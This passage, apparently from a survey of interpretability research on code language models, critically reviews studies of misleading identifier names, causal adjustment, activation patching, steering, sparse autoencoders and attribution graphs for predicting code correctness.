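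The model behaved differently when software had also obfuscated the code by encoding its text and scrambling the order of its steps. When asked to restore a readable version, the model kept wrong names in all 13 baseline runs on two programs. Yet in 15 of 17 runs on one of the programs, it also described the operation correctly, such as in a comment about repulsion next to the name `attraction`. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run. Asking for a fresh implementation reduced the share of runs with wrong names to 20% for one program and zero for the other.

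The model may have kept the wrong names because it treated the task as recovering the original text, which would include them. A wrong name in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the name misled the model. The study's single author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong, and the study covers only two programs. It suggests that a recent model can often interpret code correctly despite misleading names, but gives no reliable estimate of how often.

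### From edits to causal estimates

Researchers can't always change one property of a program without changing others. For example, programs with bugs may also be longer, and a model may predict them less accurately only because of their length. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduced do-code, a method for separating such effects.

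The researcher first draws a diagram of what might influence what. In the bug example, T is whether the code contains a bug, Y is the model's cross-entropy on it, and Z is a confounder, a property such as length that may influence both. A plain comparison of buggy and fixed code uses

p(Y | t) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z | t)

The causal version uses the adjustment formula:

p(Y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z)

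Here do(t) means setting T to a value instead of merely observing it. The only change on the right is from p(z | t) to p(z), which gives both groups the same mixture of lengths. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two adjusted averages:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Suppose that long functions have a cross-entropy of 4 bits and short ones 2 bits, whether or not they contain a bug. Suppose also that 80% of buggy functions are long, but only 40% of fixed ones are. Buggy functions then average 3.6 bits and fixed ones 2.8, even though bugs have no effect on cross-entropy. If the groups are equally large, 60% of all functions are long. If both groups are weighted to have this share of long functions, each averages 3.2 bits, so the estimated effect of bugs is zero.

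Palacio and colleagues found something similar in 64,722 real Java functions. For a small GPT-2 model they had trained on Java, the cross-entropy distributions for buggy and fixed code seemed far apart (a distance of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). After adjustment for confounding, the average effect was only −0.0002. Cross-entropy was closely related to the number of subword tokens (a correlation of 0.88), so they conclude that the apparent effect came from confounding. The 0.67 and the −0.0002 measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the amount of confounding. But the adjusted effect was about as small as the 0.0001 they got when they replaced the bug labels with random ones.

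Do-code is less successful with edits that resemble renaming. Palacio and colleagues studied pairs of functions that differ only in names, values, types, comments and layout, and estimated how the number of edits between them affects the difference in cross-entropy. With the adjustment formula, the effect was between 0.56 and 0.87, depending on the model. With instrumental variables, another standard technique, it was below 0.002. This technique needs a variable that affects the difference in cross-entropy only through the number of edits. Palacio and colleagues used the number of subwords, which is a doubtful choice because their own data suggest that it affects cross-entropy directly. Neither estimate isolates the effect of names, since the pairs differ in other ways too.

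Face/Off requires no such adjustment because each program appears in every condition, so its length and structure are the same before and after renaming. The average treatment effect is the difference between the scores. For example, confusing names lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion score by 15 percentage points. This drop is a causal effect of the renaming, but it includes any effect of the new names being split into different tokens.

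### Legitimate evidence or a shortcut

These experiments show that names influence code models. Whether the models rely on names too much depends on how a good reader of code should use them.

The two-channel theory supports using names, because programmers write them to help people understand the code. Shen and colleagues also cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, and misleading cues led them to misinterpret code at first. A reader who ignored names would usually do worse. If a function's name contradicts its code, Casalnuovo and colleagues would take that as a sign of a problem. A model that does not match `longest_word` with a description of counting positive numbers may be detecting a real problem.

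Relying on names is hardest to justify when the code alone determines the answer, as in output prediction. On that task, the strongest models could manage without informative names but still made more mistakes when the names were misleading, so they were giving weight to information they did not need. In the Face/Off study, warnings in the prompt did not remove the effect. That is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence, since someone who knows the names are unreliable should stop trusting them.

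Compared with a perfect reader, at least some models rely too heavily on names. It is less clear whether they do so more than people, because students also make mistakes with misleading names and the best comparison covers only 20 short functions. Vasson and colleagues list earlier work that reached a similarly mixed conclusion, describing names as both a source of meaning and a shortcut.

### What it means when an explanation highlights a name

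Many interpretability methods highlight the tokens a model seems to rely on. In code, these are often identifiers, as in Sharma and Fard's attention analysis. The renaming experiments suggest two very different reasons for this.

An identifier's words describe something about the program. The identifier also serves as a label, because repeating it shows that two places refer to the same variable. A model may attend to `count` because the word suggests counting, or to find where the program last set that variable. A map of the model's attention would highlight `count` in both cases. Only the second use involves the program's structure, and it should work equally well if the variable is renamed `var0`.

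Renaming can help show whether a model uses an identifier as a label or relies on the word itself. If the model gives the same answer after each identifier is consistently replaced with an anonymous name, and the explanation still highlights the same positions, the model is probably using the identifier as a label. If the answer gets worse, the model probably relied on the word. If the answer changes to fit a misleading name, that is stronger evidence that the model relied on the word.

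The amount of highlighting is also a poor guide to importance. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier, replacing the function's name lowered the quality of summaries most, although the name appeared only about once per snippet. Parameters appeared about three times on average, but replacing one lowered quality less. A method that adds up attention for each type of identifier could therefore underestimate the importance of the function name.

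An explanation can also be accurate without making the answer trustworthy. If it correctly shows that a summary depended on the function's name, the summary is only as reliable as that name. Knowing this helps when reviewing decompiled code, where the original names may be missing, or code from someone who may want to mislead.

### Renaming code and rewording English

To adapt this approach to programming languages, researchers had to follow the rules for which occurrences of a name refer to the same thing, leave the names of external functions unchanged, and keep descriptions and tests consistent with the new names. They can check automatically that the program's structure has not changed, whereas a comparable experiment in English usually needs new sentences and people to judge what they mean.

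Shen and colleagues compare the main finding with work on deciding whether one English sentence follows from another, where researchers built counterexamples to expose models that relied on superficial cues. For example, "The dog chased the cat" does not imply "The cat chased the dog", but a model that relies on shared words may predict that it does. Models of code and English can both depend on words that usually indicate the right answer, even where the structure shows that the answer they suggest is wrong.

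Renaming is a controlled causal test of what affects a model's output, and the experiment with two descriptions shows the direction of the effect, but neither can show how the effect arises inside the model. The model might never represent what the code does, or it might represent this correctly and still answer based on the name. Both would produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires changing the model's internal states.

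## Activation patching when names contradict the code

The renaming experiments show that a misleading name can change a model's answer, but they don't show where in the model this happens. Researchers can narrow down the location with activation patching, by copying one internal state at a time from one run into another.

### From English sentences to pairs of programs

Two 2022 studies of English helped make patching a standard tool. Meng and colleagues used it to find where GPT models store facts. They added random noise to some of a model's internal states, then looked for states from an undisturbed run that restored the right answer. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, as when it should continue "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with "Anna". They traced this ability to a circuit, a small group of attention heads that pass information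 to one another in several steps. Researchers have since patched models on many other English tasks, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) lists entity tracking and question answering among them.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching on programs whose names or comments contradict the code. A simplified version of one of their examples is a function that tests whether a number is even:

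```python
def is_even(x):
    return x % 2 == 0
```

For the input 4, the function returns `True`. If its name becomes `is_odd` and nothing else changes, it still returns `True`, but the name now suggests `False`. Patching traces the effect of the name as follows:

1. Run the model on the `is_odd` prompt, the source, and store the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the `is_even` prompt, the destination, and record how strongly it prefers one answer to the other.
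3. Run the `is_even` prompt again, but replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the stored one. The later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the model's preference has moved towards that of the source run.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for every token from the edited one onwards.

Earlier tokens don't need testing. These models read from left to right, so the states before the edit are the same in both runs.

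### The recovery score

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let m be the logit of the source's answer minus that of the destination's answer, here `False` minus `True`. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

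Suppose m is 1.5 in the source run and −2.5 in the destination run, a gap of 4. If the patch raises m from −2.5 to 0.5, it closes 3 of the 4 points, so the recovery is 0.75 and the model now answers `False`. If the patch raises m only to −1, the recovery is 0.375, but the model still answers `True`. A patch can therefore get a fairly high score without changing the answer.

The score becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the name hardly affects the model and the gap is only 0.02, a shift of 0.02 counts as full recovery. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore ran a check that left out pairs with a gap below 0.1.

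They also patched in both directions, because the two can give different results. For example, if the right answer requires two states at once, copying one good state into a bad run will not repair it, but copying one bad state into a good run will break it.

### Programs that say one thing and do another

Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In each set, the first function has a name or comment that matches its code. The second changes the name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, for example from `0` to `1`. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict each function's output. The table shows how often their predictions matched the code's actual output.

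| Model | Matching | Name or comment changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, but much of this fall comes from how the researchers chose the programs. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the matching version correctly and then followed the misleading cue in the other version. Because each pair guarantees a loss for at least one model in four, average accuracy would have fallen by 25 points even if no other answers had changed. This selection makes sense for patching, which needs a difference to trace, but the 39.7 points do not estimate how often misleading names cause these models to make errors in ordinary code.

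Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading cue, and these made up as much as 49% of all answers to conflicting programs. A match is weak evidence that the cue caused the error when a function returns only `True` or `False`, since a careless mistake would also match the cue. It is stronger evidence when a function has many possible results.

The models also had to write three test cases for each function. On average, the share of correct test cases fell by about 32 percentage points when the cue contradicted the code. The researchers had selected these same programs by output prediction, so the selection did not guarantee a fall in this task. Between 18% and 42% of the test cases expected the result that the cue suggested. Up to 15% were correct but could not expose the conflict. For example, if `count_positive` wrongly counted zero as positive, a test with the list 3, −1 would still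 pass because the list contains no zero.

### Tracing the conflict through the layers

Patching had the largest effects in three places in the models, which have 28 or 32 layers. At the edited token, recovery typically peaked around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01. At the last token of the prompt, it peaked around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. Between these, a few other tokens mattered most around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52. Abdelsalam and colleagues call these carrier tokens, which they define as tokens where patching closes at least 30% of the gap.

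The results for the edited token and the last token follow almost entirely from how a transformer works. In the first layers, the state for "even" holds little besides the word itself, so replacing it with the state for "odd" is nearly the same as editing the prompt. In the final layers, the model turns the last token's state directly into its answer, so copying that state also copies the answer. Scores close to 1 confirm that the procedure works, but any model that responds to the edit should produce them.

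Across 720 patching runs, the median was one carrier token per run, so the information often passes through very few tokens on its way to the answer. The mean was 3.67 because some runs had many more. In one parity example with Qwen2.5, the carrier was the `0` in the code, so information about the function's description had reached a token in the function's body.

Patching shows that the hidden state at this `0` matters, but not whether the model compares the description with the code there. The `0` could instead be a convenient place to store information that a later layer collects. Patching the whole hidden state also does not identify the attention heads or neurons responsible, which Abdelsalam and colleagues leave to future work.

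For test cases, the researchers supplied each test up to the expected value, as in `assert compute(4) ==`, and patched the model as it filled in the rest. The order was similar, but after appearing in the carriers in the original prompt at layers 8 to 10, information also appeared at layers 11 to 13 in the part of the test that the model had written.

These results do not show whether a misled model fails to work out what the code does, or works it out but follows the name anyway. When the researchers copied a state from the `is_even` run into the `is_odd` run, the model's preference moved towards the correct answer, `True`. But the name `is_even` also suggests `True`, so the shift may have come from that name rather than from the code. Copying the state from a run with a neutral name, such as `func0`, would be a stronger test, because only the code would then support `True`.

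The pairs with changed code are more useful here because their names and comments are identical, so any gap between the runs must come from the code. Whenever such a gap appeared, the models had responded to the code at least somewhat, but they could have responded to the difference between `0` and `1` without working out what the function does.

### Making two programs line up

The patching operation needed no change for code, but the programs had to meet strict conditions. Both versions had to be valid Python and have the same number of tokens, or a state from one run would have no counterpart in the other. Abdelsalam and colleagues used four models with different tokenizers, so each edit had to preserve the token count under every tokenizer. Changing `count_positive` to `longest_word`, as in the renaming experiments, could easily alter the count. Patching also required two definite outputs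 to compare.

English prompts also have to line up, and Wang and colleagues likewise compared two possible answers. For code, these conditions mostly limit the method to short functions with small, local edits. Abdelsalam and colleagues caution that their design may not work for larger files or for conflicts spread over several functions.

### The docstring circuit

Earlier work on a smaller model went further and identified the attention heads that carry out a task in Python. The model had four layers, no feed-forward parts, and training data in both English and Python. The task was to complete a docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a function. In one common style, a docstring lists the function's parameters in order:

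```text
def resize(image, width, height):
    :param image: the picture
    :param width: the new width
    :param
```

The next word should be `height`. The researchers replaced some of the names with random words, patched hidden states to see where the information went, and then patched individual heads to see what moved it. The main steps in this example would be as follows:

1. A head in layer 1, working at the last `:param`, finds `width`, the parameter that the docstring described most recently.
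2. Heads in layers 1 and 2 pass information about `width` in the function's first line to the comma after it and then to `height`. The state at `height` now records which parameter came before it.
3. Two heads in layer 3 use this record to find `height` and copy it to the end.

To test the circuit, the researchers kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with those from different prompts. The eight heads chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% for guessing, so they explain a good part of the behaviour but not all of it. Keeping three more heads raised the figure to 58%.

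Several of the components are familiar from models of English. The head in step 1 acts as an induction head, since it attends to what followed the previous `:param`. The heads in step 2 attend to preceding tokens, and those in step 3 resemble the "name mover" heads that Wang and colleagues found copying the right name to the end of an English sentence. The similarity in mechanism is real, but we should most expect it on a task like this, which consists of finding and repeating a name. The names were random words, so the model could use them only as labels.

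One of the heads acted as an induction head at `:param` but attended to preceding tokens at a comma. A match between an English and a code component therefore means that they do the same thing in a particular context, and the same head may behave differently elsewhere.

### Following a variable to its value

Docstring completion requires finding a name but not its value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied variable binding, the ability to connect a variable with its value. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on artificial programs such as this one (theirs had 17 lines):

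```text
k = 2
b = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `w`. To answer, the model has to follow the chain from `w` to `j` to `k` to 2 and ignore `b`. By the end of training, it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

The model learned this in stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a number, which made it right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to pick the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which often happened to be correct. It learned to follow the chain only later.

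To see how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched states from the changed program into the original. In most programs, the number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, mainly through heads in layers 6 to 9. Heads in layer 11 then moved it to the end. But the general method worked alongside the model's early shortcut rather than replacing it: when the answer was on the first line, the model often still used the shortcut and sent the number to the end almost immediately.

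They also tested whether the model stores numbers and variable names in separate groups of directions in its hidden states. Swapping only the 10 number directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping the 26 name directions did so 87% of the time. The researchers had found these directions with probes, and the swaps showed that the model uses them.

In these programs, the tokens in the middle matter because they are the links in the chain. The carrier tokens in the study by Abdelsalam and colleagues have no such explanation. But the artificial programs also lack the problem that makes ordinary code hard to interpret, because their variables are single letters and no name can suggest a value. As with the Karel model, no person wrote the training programs, so the model's ability does not come from the naturalness of software.

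Models of ordinary text also bind names to values. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found that Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors to an entity and its attribute, and that researchers can transplant these vectors between tasks. This mechanism broadly resembles the one in the artificial-program model, but nobody has shown that they are the same.

Even models of English can differ in the heads they use. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models of about a billion parameters on naming the city connected with a person. In Pythia, removing one group of heads lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 32.8%. In OLMo and OLMoE, removing groups chosen by the same rule had almost no effect or slightly improved the result. The heads that mattered in OLMoE attended to the previous token. So if a code model uses different heads from an English one,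 the difference may have nothing to do with code.

### Steering type predictions

A patch comes from one prompt, while a steering vector is usually an average over many, so steering can show whether different programs need a similar correction. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) applied steering to type prediction, the task of predicting whether a variable holds, for example, a string or a number. They started with real Python and TypeScript programs for which StarCoderBase, a code model, predicted the right type. Then they renamed variables or types, or removed type annotations, without changing what the program does, until the model predicted the wrong type.

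For each layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden state A before the edits (x⁺) and after them (x⁻):

t = average of A(x⁺) − A(x⁻)

They added this vector to the model's states for edited programs they had not used to calculate it. Unlike Abdelsalam and colleagues, they intervened only at the last token of the prompt, a marker that tells the model to fill in the missing text. Every prompt ends with this marker, so the two programs didn't need to be the same length, and the researchers could use ordinary code from GitHub. However, intervening only at this token could not show how information travels from an edited name to the end of the prompt.

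The table shows how many of the mistakes in Python the vector and a random vector each corrected in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Edits | 1B, steering | 1B, random | 7B, steering | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Annotations removed | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Types renamed | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| All kinds of edit | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

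The test needs the random vectors as a control because it includes only programs that the model got wrong. Accuracy therefore starts at zero, and any disturbance can only leave it there or raise it. But when types had been renamed, the steering vectors clearly did more than disturb the model.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a sound mechanism for predicting types and that the edits keep them from recognising the task. This conclusion fits the results for renamed types much better than those for renamed variables, where steering corrected only 7 percentage points more of the smaller model's mistakes than a random vector did. Most of the errors that appear when variables are renamed must have another cause, or at least one that a single average vector cannot correct.

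Vectors from one language often worked in the other. With renamed types, a vector from TypeScript corrected 85% of the smaller model's mistakes in Python, compared with 90% for a vector from Python. A vector from Python corrected 77% in TypeScript, slightly more than the vector from TypeScript. This is causal evidence that the model represents something about the task similarly in both languages. But with renamed variables, the Python vector corrected only 20% of the mistakes in TypeScript, fewer than the 26% corrected by a random vector.

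Vasson and colleagues had less success steering the roles of variables, possibly because they added a vector at every token as the model wrote a whole program, which created many opportunities to break something. Lucchetti and Guha changed only a single position before a short answer.

### The same calculation in English and code

A more direct way to compare English and code is to give one model the same problem in both. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same simple arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python. They chose these models because their tokenizers treat every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, which again made the prompts easier to compare.

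For each format, the researchers used patching to rank the feed-forward neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. Some of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, removing these shared neurons severely damaged the model's arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons were also enough to recover most of the performance when the researchers replaced the activity of the other late neurons with averages.

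The researchers then looked for problems that the model solved in Python but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the Python run into the symbolic run. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. Copying from word problems to symbols worked about as well, while copying random neurons corrected almost none of the mistakes.

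Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit for arithmetic and that mistakes arise when its neurons are in the wrong state. Part of this result has a simpler explanation. They copied activity at the last token from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer there from about layer 19, so the copying may have transferred a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. For addition, about four fifths of the labels they assigned to the shared neurons describe the result, such as its range or digits, rather than the numbers to be added. The formats certainly share the last part of the process, in which the model selects a number.

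The earlier step, in which attention heads bring the numbers together, may differ between problems written in symbols, word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which the heads that do this for problems in symbols were not enough for word problems or code. They did not alter attention in their own experiments, so they could not test this.

### Where the match with English ends

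The closest matches between code and English are in components that find, copy or output a token. The docstring circuit reuses types of attention head known from English, and the arithmetic study found the same neurons at work in both. Both results are causal, and the arithmetic study also includes random controls. They support the expectation that models handle repetition and simple retrieval similarly in text and code.

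There is not yet a comparable English result for the conflict between names and code. The nearest counterpart may be *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which patches models that have learned two contradictory facts about the same subject. But those facts are stored in the model, whereas the conflicting names and code are both in the prompt. The study also patches only the last token, so it could not reveal any carrier tokens. A better comparison would be a short English text whose title contradicts its content, with a question about the content. Patching it in the same way as the code prompts would show whether information from the title also passes through a few words in the middle layers before it reaches the answer.

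## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs for code correctness

Activation patching can show that a hidden state affects the answer, but a hidden state carries many kinds of information. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to split this information into separate features, and have used them to look for signs that a program is correct. Attribution graphs map how such features influence one another and the output.

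### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron may respond to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) uses this example to explain why neurons are a poor unit for studying code. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model gives each concept its own direction in the hidden state and lets the directions overlap. The model can then represent more concepts than the hidden state has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time.

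Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers but the model must represent three concepts, each with its own direction: "loop" (1, 0), "string" (−0.5, 0.87) and "error" (−0.5, −0.87). Every concept changes the first number, so that number has no single meaning. If only "loop" is present, with a strength of 2, the state is (2, 0). Comparing this state with each direction by dot product gives scores of 2, −1 and −1. Discarding every score below a threshold, say 0.5, leaves only "loop".

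A sparse autoencoder does the same with many more directions, which it has to learn. It has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into feature activations a(x), and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the state:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a(x) · W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W, the vectors b and the thresholds to minimise

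loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, the autoencoder reconstructs (2, 0) exactly with one feature, so the loss is λ. If "loop" and "string" are both present at strength 2, the state is (1, 1.73) and the scores are 1, 1 and −2. The autoencoder then finds the right concepts but at half their strength, and the loss is about 1 + 2λ.

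This procedure doesn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats sparse autoencoders as sets of linear probes without known labels. A researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### The code-error feature and what followed

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic's summary of the work lists features for programming syntax, such as function calls, and more abstract features that respond to bugs in code. This suggested that a large model might represent errors in general, not only particular kinds of faulty text.

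*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the bug feature in particular but objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Likewise, a feature can respond most strongly to buggy code and still be active mostly on code without bugs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede et al., 2025) tested whether features from existing sparse autoencoders could distinguish buggy functions from repaired ones. The researchers used three collections containing 740 buggy functions, each paired with its repaired version. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features whose activation differed most within pairs. With features from a small Gemma model, the F1 score was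 0.89 on the smallest collection and 0.67 on HumanEval, where people had inserted the bugs deliberately. On the largest collection, features from GPT-2 Small gave 0.76. These scores beat those of GraphCodeBERT and two other transformers that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

However, F1 can overstate how well a classifier works. Half the functions are buggy, so calling every function buggy would also give an F1 of 0.67. The 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. The paired design helps because both versions attempt the same task, so the classifier can't succeed just by recognising difficult tasks. It could still rely on superficial traces of a repair, such as an added condition.

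Melo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing a study in which sparse autoencoders fitted to untrained transformers produced features that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. They also didn't train the same classifier directly on the original hidden states, and it might have done just as well there without an autoencoder.

### Predicting failure before the code exists

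Tahimic and Cheng took their method from research on hallucination in natural language. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) had found directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, well enough to recall facts about it. Changing these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer. It also disrupted attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last token.

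Tahimic and Cheng studied whether a model will solve a coding problem, rather than whether it recognizes an entity. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters, Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line `# Solution:`. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and used Google DeepMind's pretrained sparse autoencoders to split it into features.

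They used half the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for their analysis. After excluding features that were often active on general text, they searched all 26 layers. For prediction, they looked for features whose average strength differed most between problems that the model failed and problems that it solved, relative to the variation within each group:

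t = (mean_fail − mean_pass) / √(sd²_fail / N_fail + sd²_pass / N_pass)

For steering, they wanted features that work more like switches, so they compared how often each feature was active:

separation = share of solved problems with the feature active − share of failed problems with it active

They reversed the signs to find features for the opposite outcome. The best separation was 0.221, so even the best feature was active on only 22 percentage points more of the solved problems than of the failed ones.

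Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model has a reliable signal for incorrect code but not for correct code, because the feature for incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821 and the feature for correct code had a score of 0.504. The table compares both features with a rule that always gives the same answer, assuming that 29.9% of the programs in the test portion pass.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
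|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that predicts failure | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always predict failure | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Feature that predicts success | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always predict success | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.460 |

F1 combines precision, the share of predictions of an outcome that are right, with recall, the share of actual cases found. The failure feature does no better than always predicting failure, while the success feature does slightly better than always predicting success. The apparent asymmetry between them therefore comes from how often the model fails. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the F1 for failure rose to 0.986, which they took as a sign of robustness. But always predicting failure would give the same score if about 97% of the programs failed.

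A fairer measure is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success in the right order. Both features scored about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, so they carry some information. Di Cicco's linear probe scored far higher, and in that study even prompt length scored slightly higher than these features. Di Cicco used different models and tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show why a study of sparse autoencoders needs simple baselines.

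Tahimic and Cheng measured both features before there was any code to inspect, so the features could reflect only the problem and the model's preparation for answering it. Yet they describe the failure feature as an anomaly detector and think the success feature mistakes well-formatted wrong code for correct code. They based these descriptions largely on which output tokens each feature makes more likely. For the failure feature, these include `None` and words in several other languages.

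### What steering repaired and broke

To steer towards correct code, Tahimic and Cheng added the chosen feature's decoder direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state. With α = 29, this repaired 4.04% of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66% of those that had passed. The model would normally solve 299 of 1,000 problems. Steering would fix about 28 programs and break about 44, leaving about 283 problems solved.

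Some repairs were substantial. One program was meant to count how often each character occurs in a string, but returned zero for every character. After steering, the model wrote a loop that counted them. But the feature mostly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comment markers, so it may help by pushing the model towards a longer, conventionally laid-out solution rather than by representing correctness.

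At α = 287, the feature for incorrect code made the model repeat the digit 8, and most of the tokens the feature promotes are forms of "eight". The researchers concluded that their selection method had not found a suitable feature.

They propose steering only when the prediction feature predicts failure. At the reported precision and recall, this would hardly help, because the feature would predict failure for about 98% of problems, including about 292 of the 299 that the model would have solved without steering.

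In another experiment, Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the success direction into the residual stream:

W_new = W − W · dᵀ · d

This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that did not distinguish success from failure. The difference shows that the choice of direction matters. But the model often produced only comments or nothing at all, which suggests that the direction is necessary for writing code. It doesn't show that the direction distinguishes correct code from incorrect code.

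The researchers also found that steering towards correct code increased attention to the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, while steering towards incorrect code reduced it by 12.7. They infer that success depends on attending to the tests more than to the description, which could be useful advice for writing prompts. But the experiment compares steered models, one of them badly disrupted, rather than successful and unsuccessful attempts by a normal model. Removing the tests or the description from the prompt would check this inference more directly.

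### Building an attribution graph

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of correctness in the connections between features, because a feature's activation does not show how the feature affects the rest of the model. It adapts a method that Zhao and colleagues used in 2025 to check step-by-step reasoning, and treats each line of a program as a step.

The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a feed-forward layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the same hidden state. It builds a graph for each line as follows:

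1. Run the model and replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder. Add an error node for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the total stays the same.
2. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from this run. Each feature's influence on later features then becomes a simple sum of contributions.
3. Draw an edge from each node to the later nodes it influences. The nodes are input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens.
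4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

The weight of an edge from node i to node j is

wᵢⱼ = aᵢ · (v_in,jᵀ · Jᵢⱼ · v_out,i)

Here aᵢ is the activation of node i, v_out,i is the direction it writes, and v_in,j is the direction that node j reads. The matrix Jᵢⱼ describes how the fixed parts of the network transform the signal from i to j. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of that activation adds 0.2 to another feature's input, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6.

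He and colleagues then summarised each graph with a fixed list of numbers. These describe the graph's size, the strength of its features, and its shape, such as how many separate pieces it has, how densely its nodes connect, and whether many paths run through a few of them. They also measure how much influence comes from error nodes and how confident the model is in its next token. A classifier built from decision trees used these numbers to predict whether the line was correct.

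Correct and incorrect lines differed in several of these properties. The gap was about half a standard deviation for the number of active features. The researchers interpret such differences as signs of sound or fragmented reasoning. For example, they take a large influence from error nodes to mean that the model relies on opaque shortcuts. But it could also mean that the transcoders, which were trained on other text, reproduce unfamiliar code badly.

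### CodeCircuit across programming languages

The researchers tested the classifier on Python, Java and C++ code that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b wrote for MBPP problems. The table shows its AUROC, in per cent, alongside the best result from a classifier trained on another language and the best result from eight baselines, which include the uncertainty of the model's output.

| Language tested | Trained on the same language | Best transfer | Best baseline |
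|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 55.4 (from Java) | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 62.2 (from Python) | 57.5 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 59.3 (from Java) | 59.1 |

The graphs contain some information about the labels in all three languages, but most of it does not transfer between languages. The classifier did best on Python, but when it was trained on another language, its predictions for Python were only slightly better than guessing. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that errors have "universal structural pathologies", because every transferred classifier beat one baseline, the probability of the model's most likely token. The advantage almost disappears for C++ when the comparison is with the best baseline.

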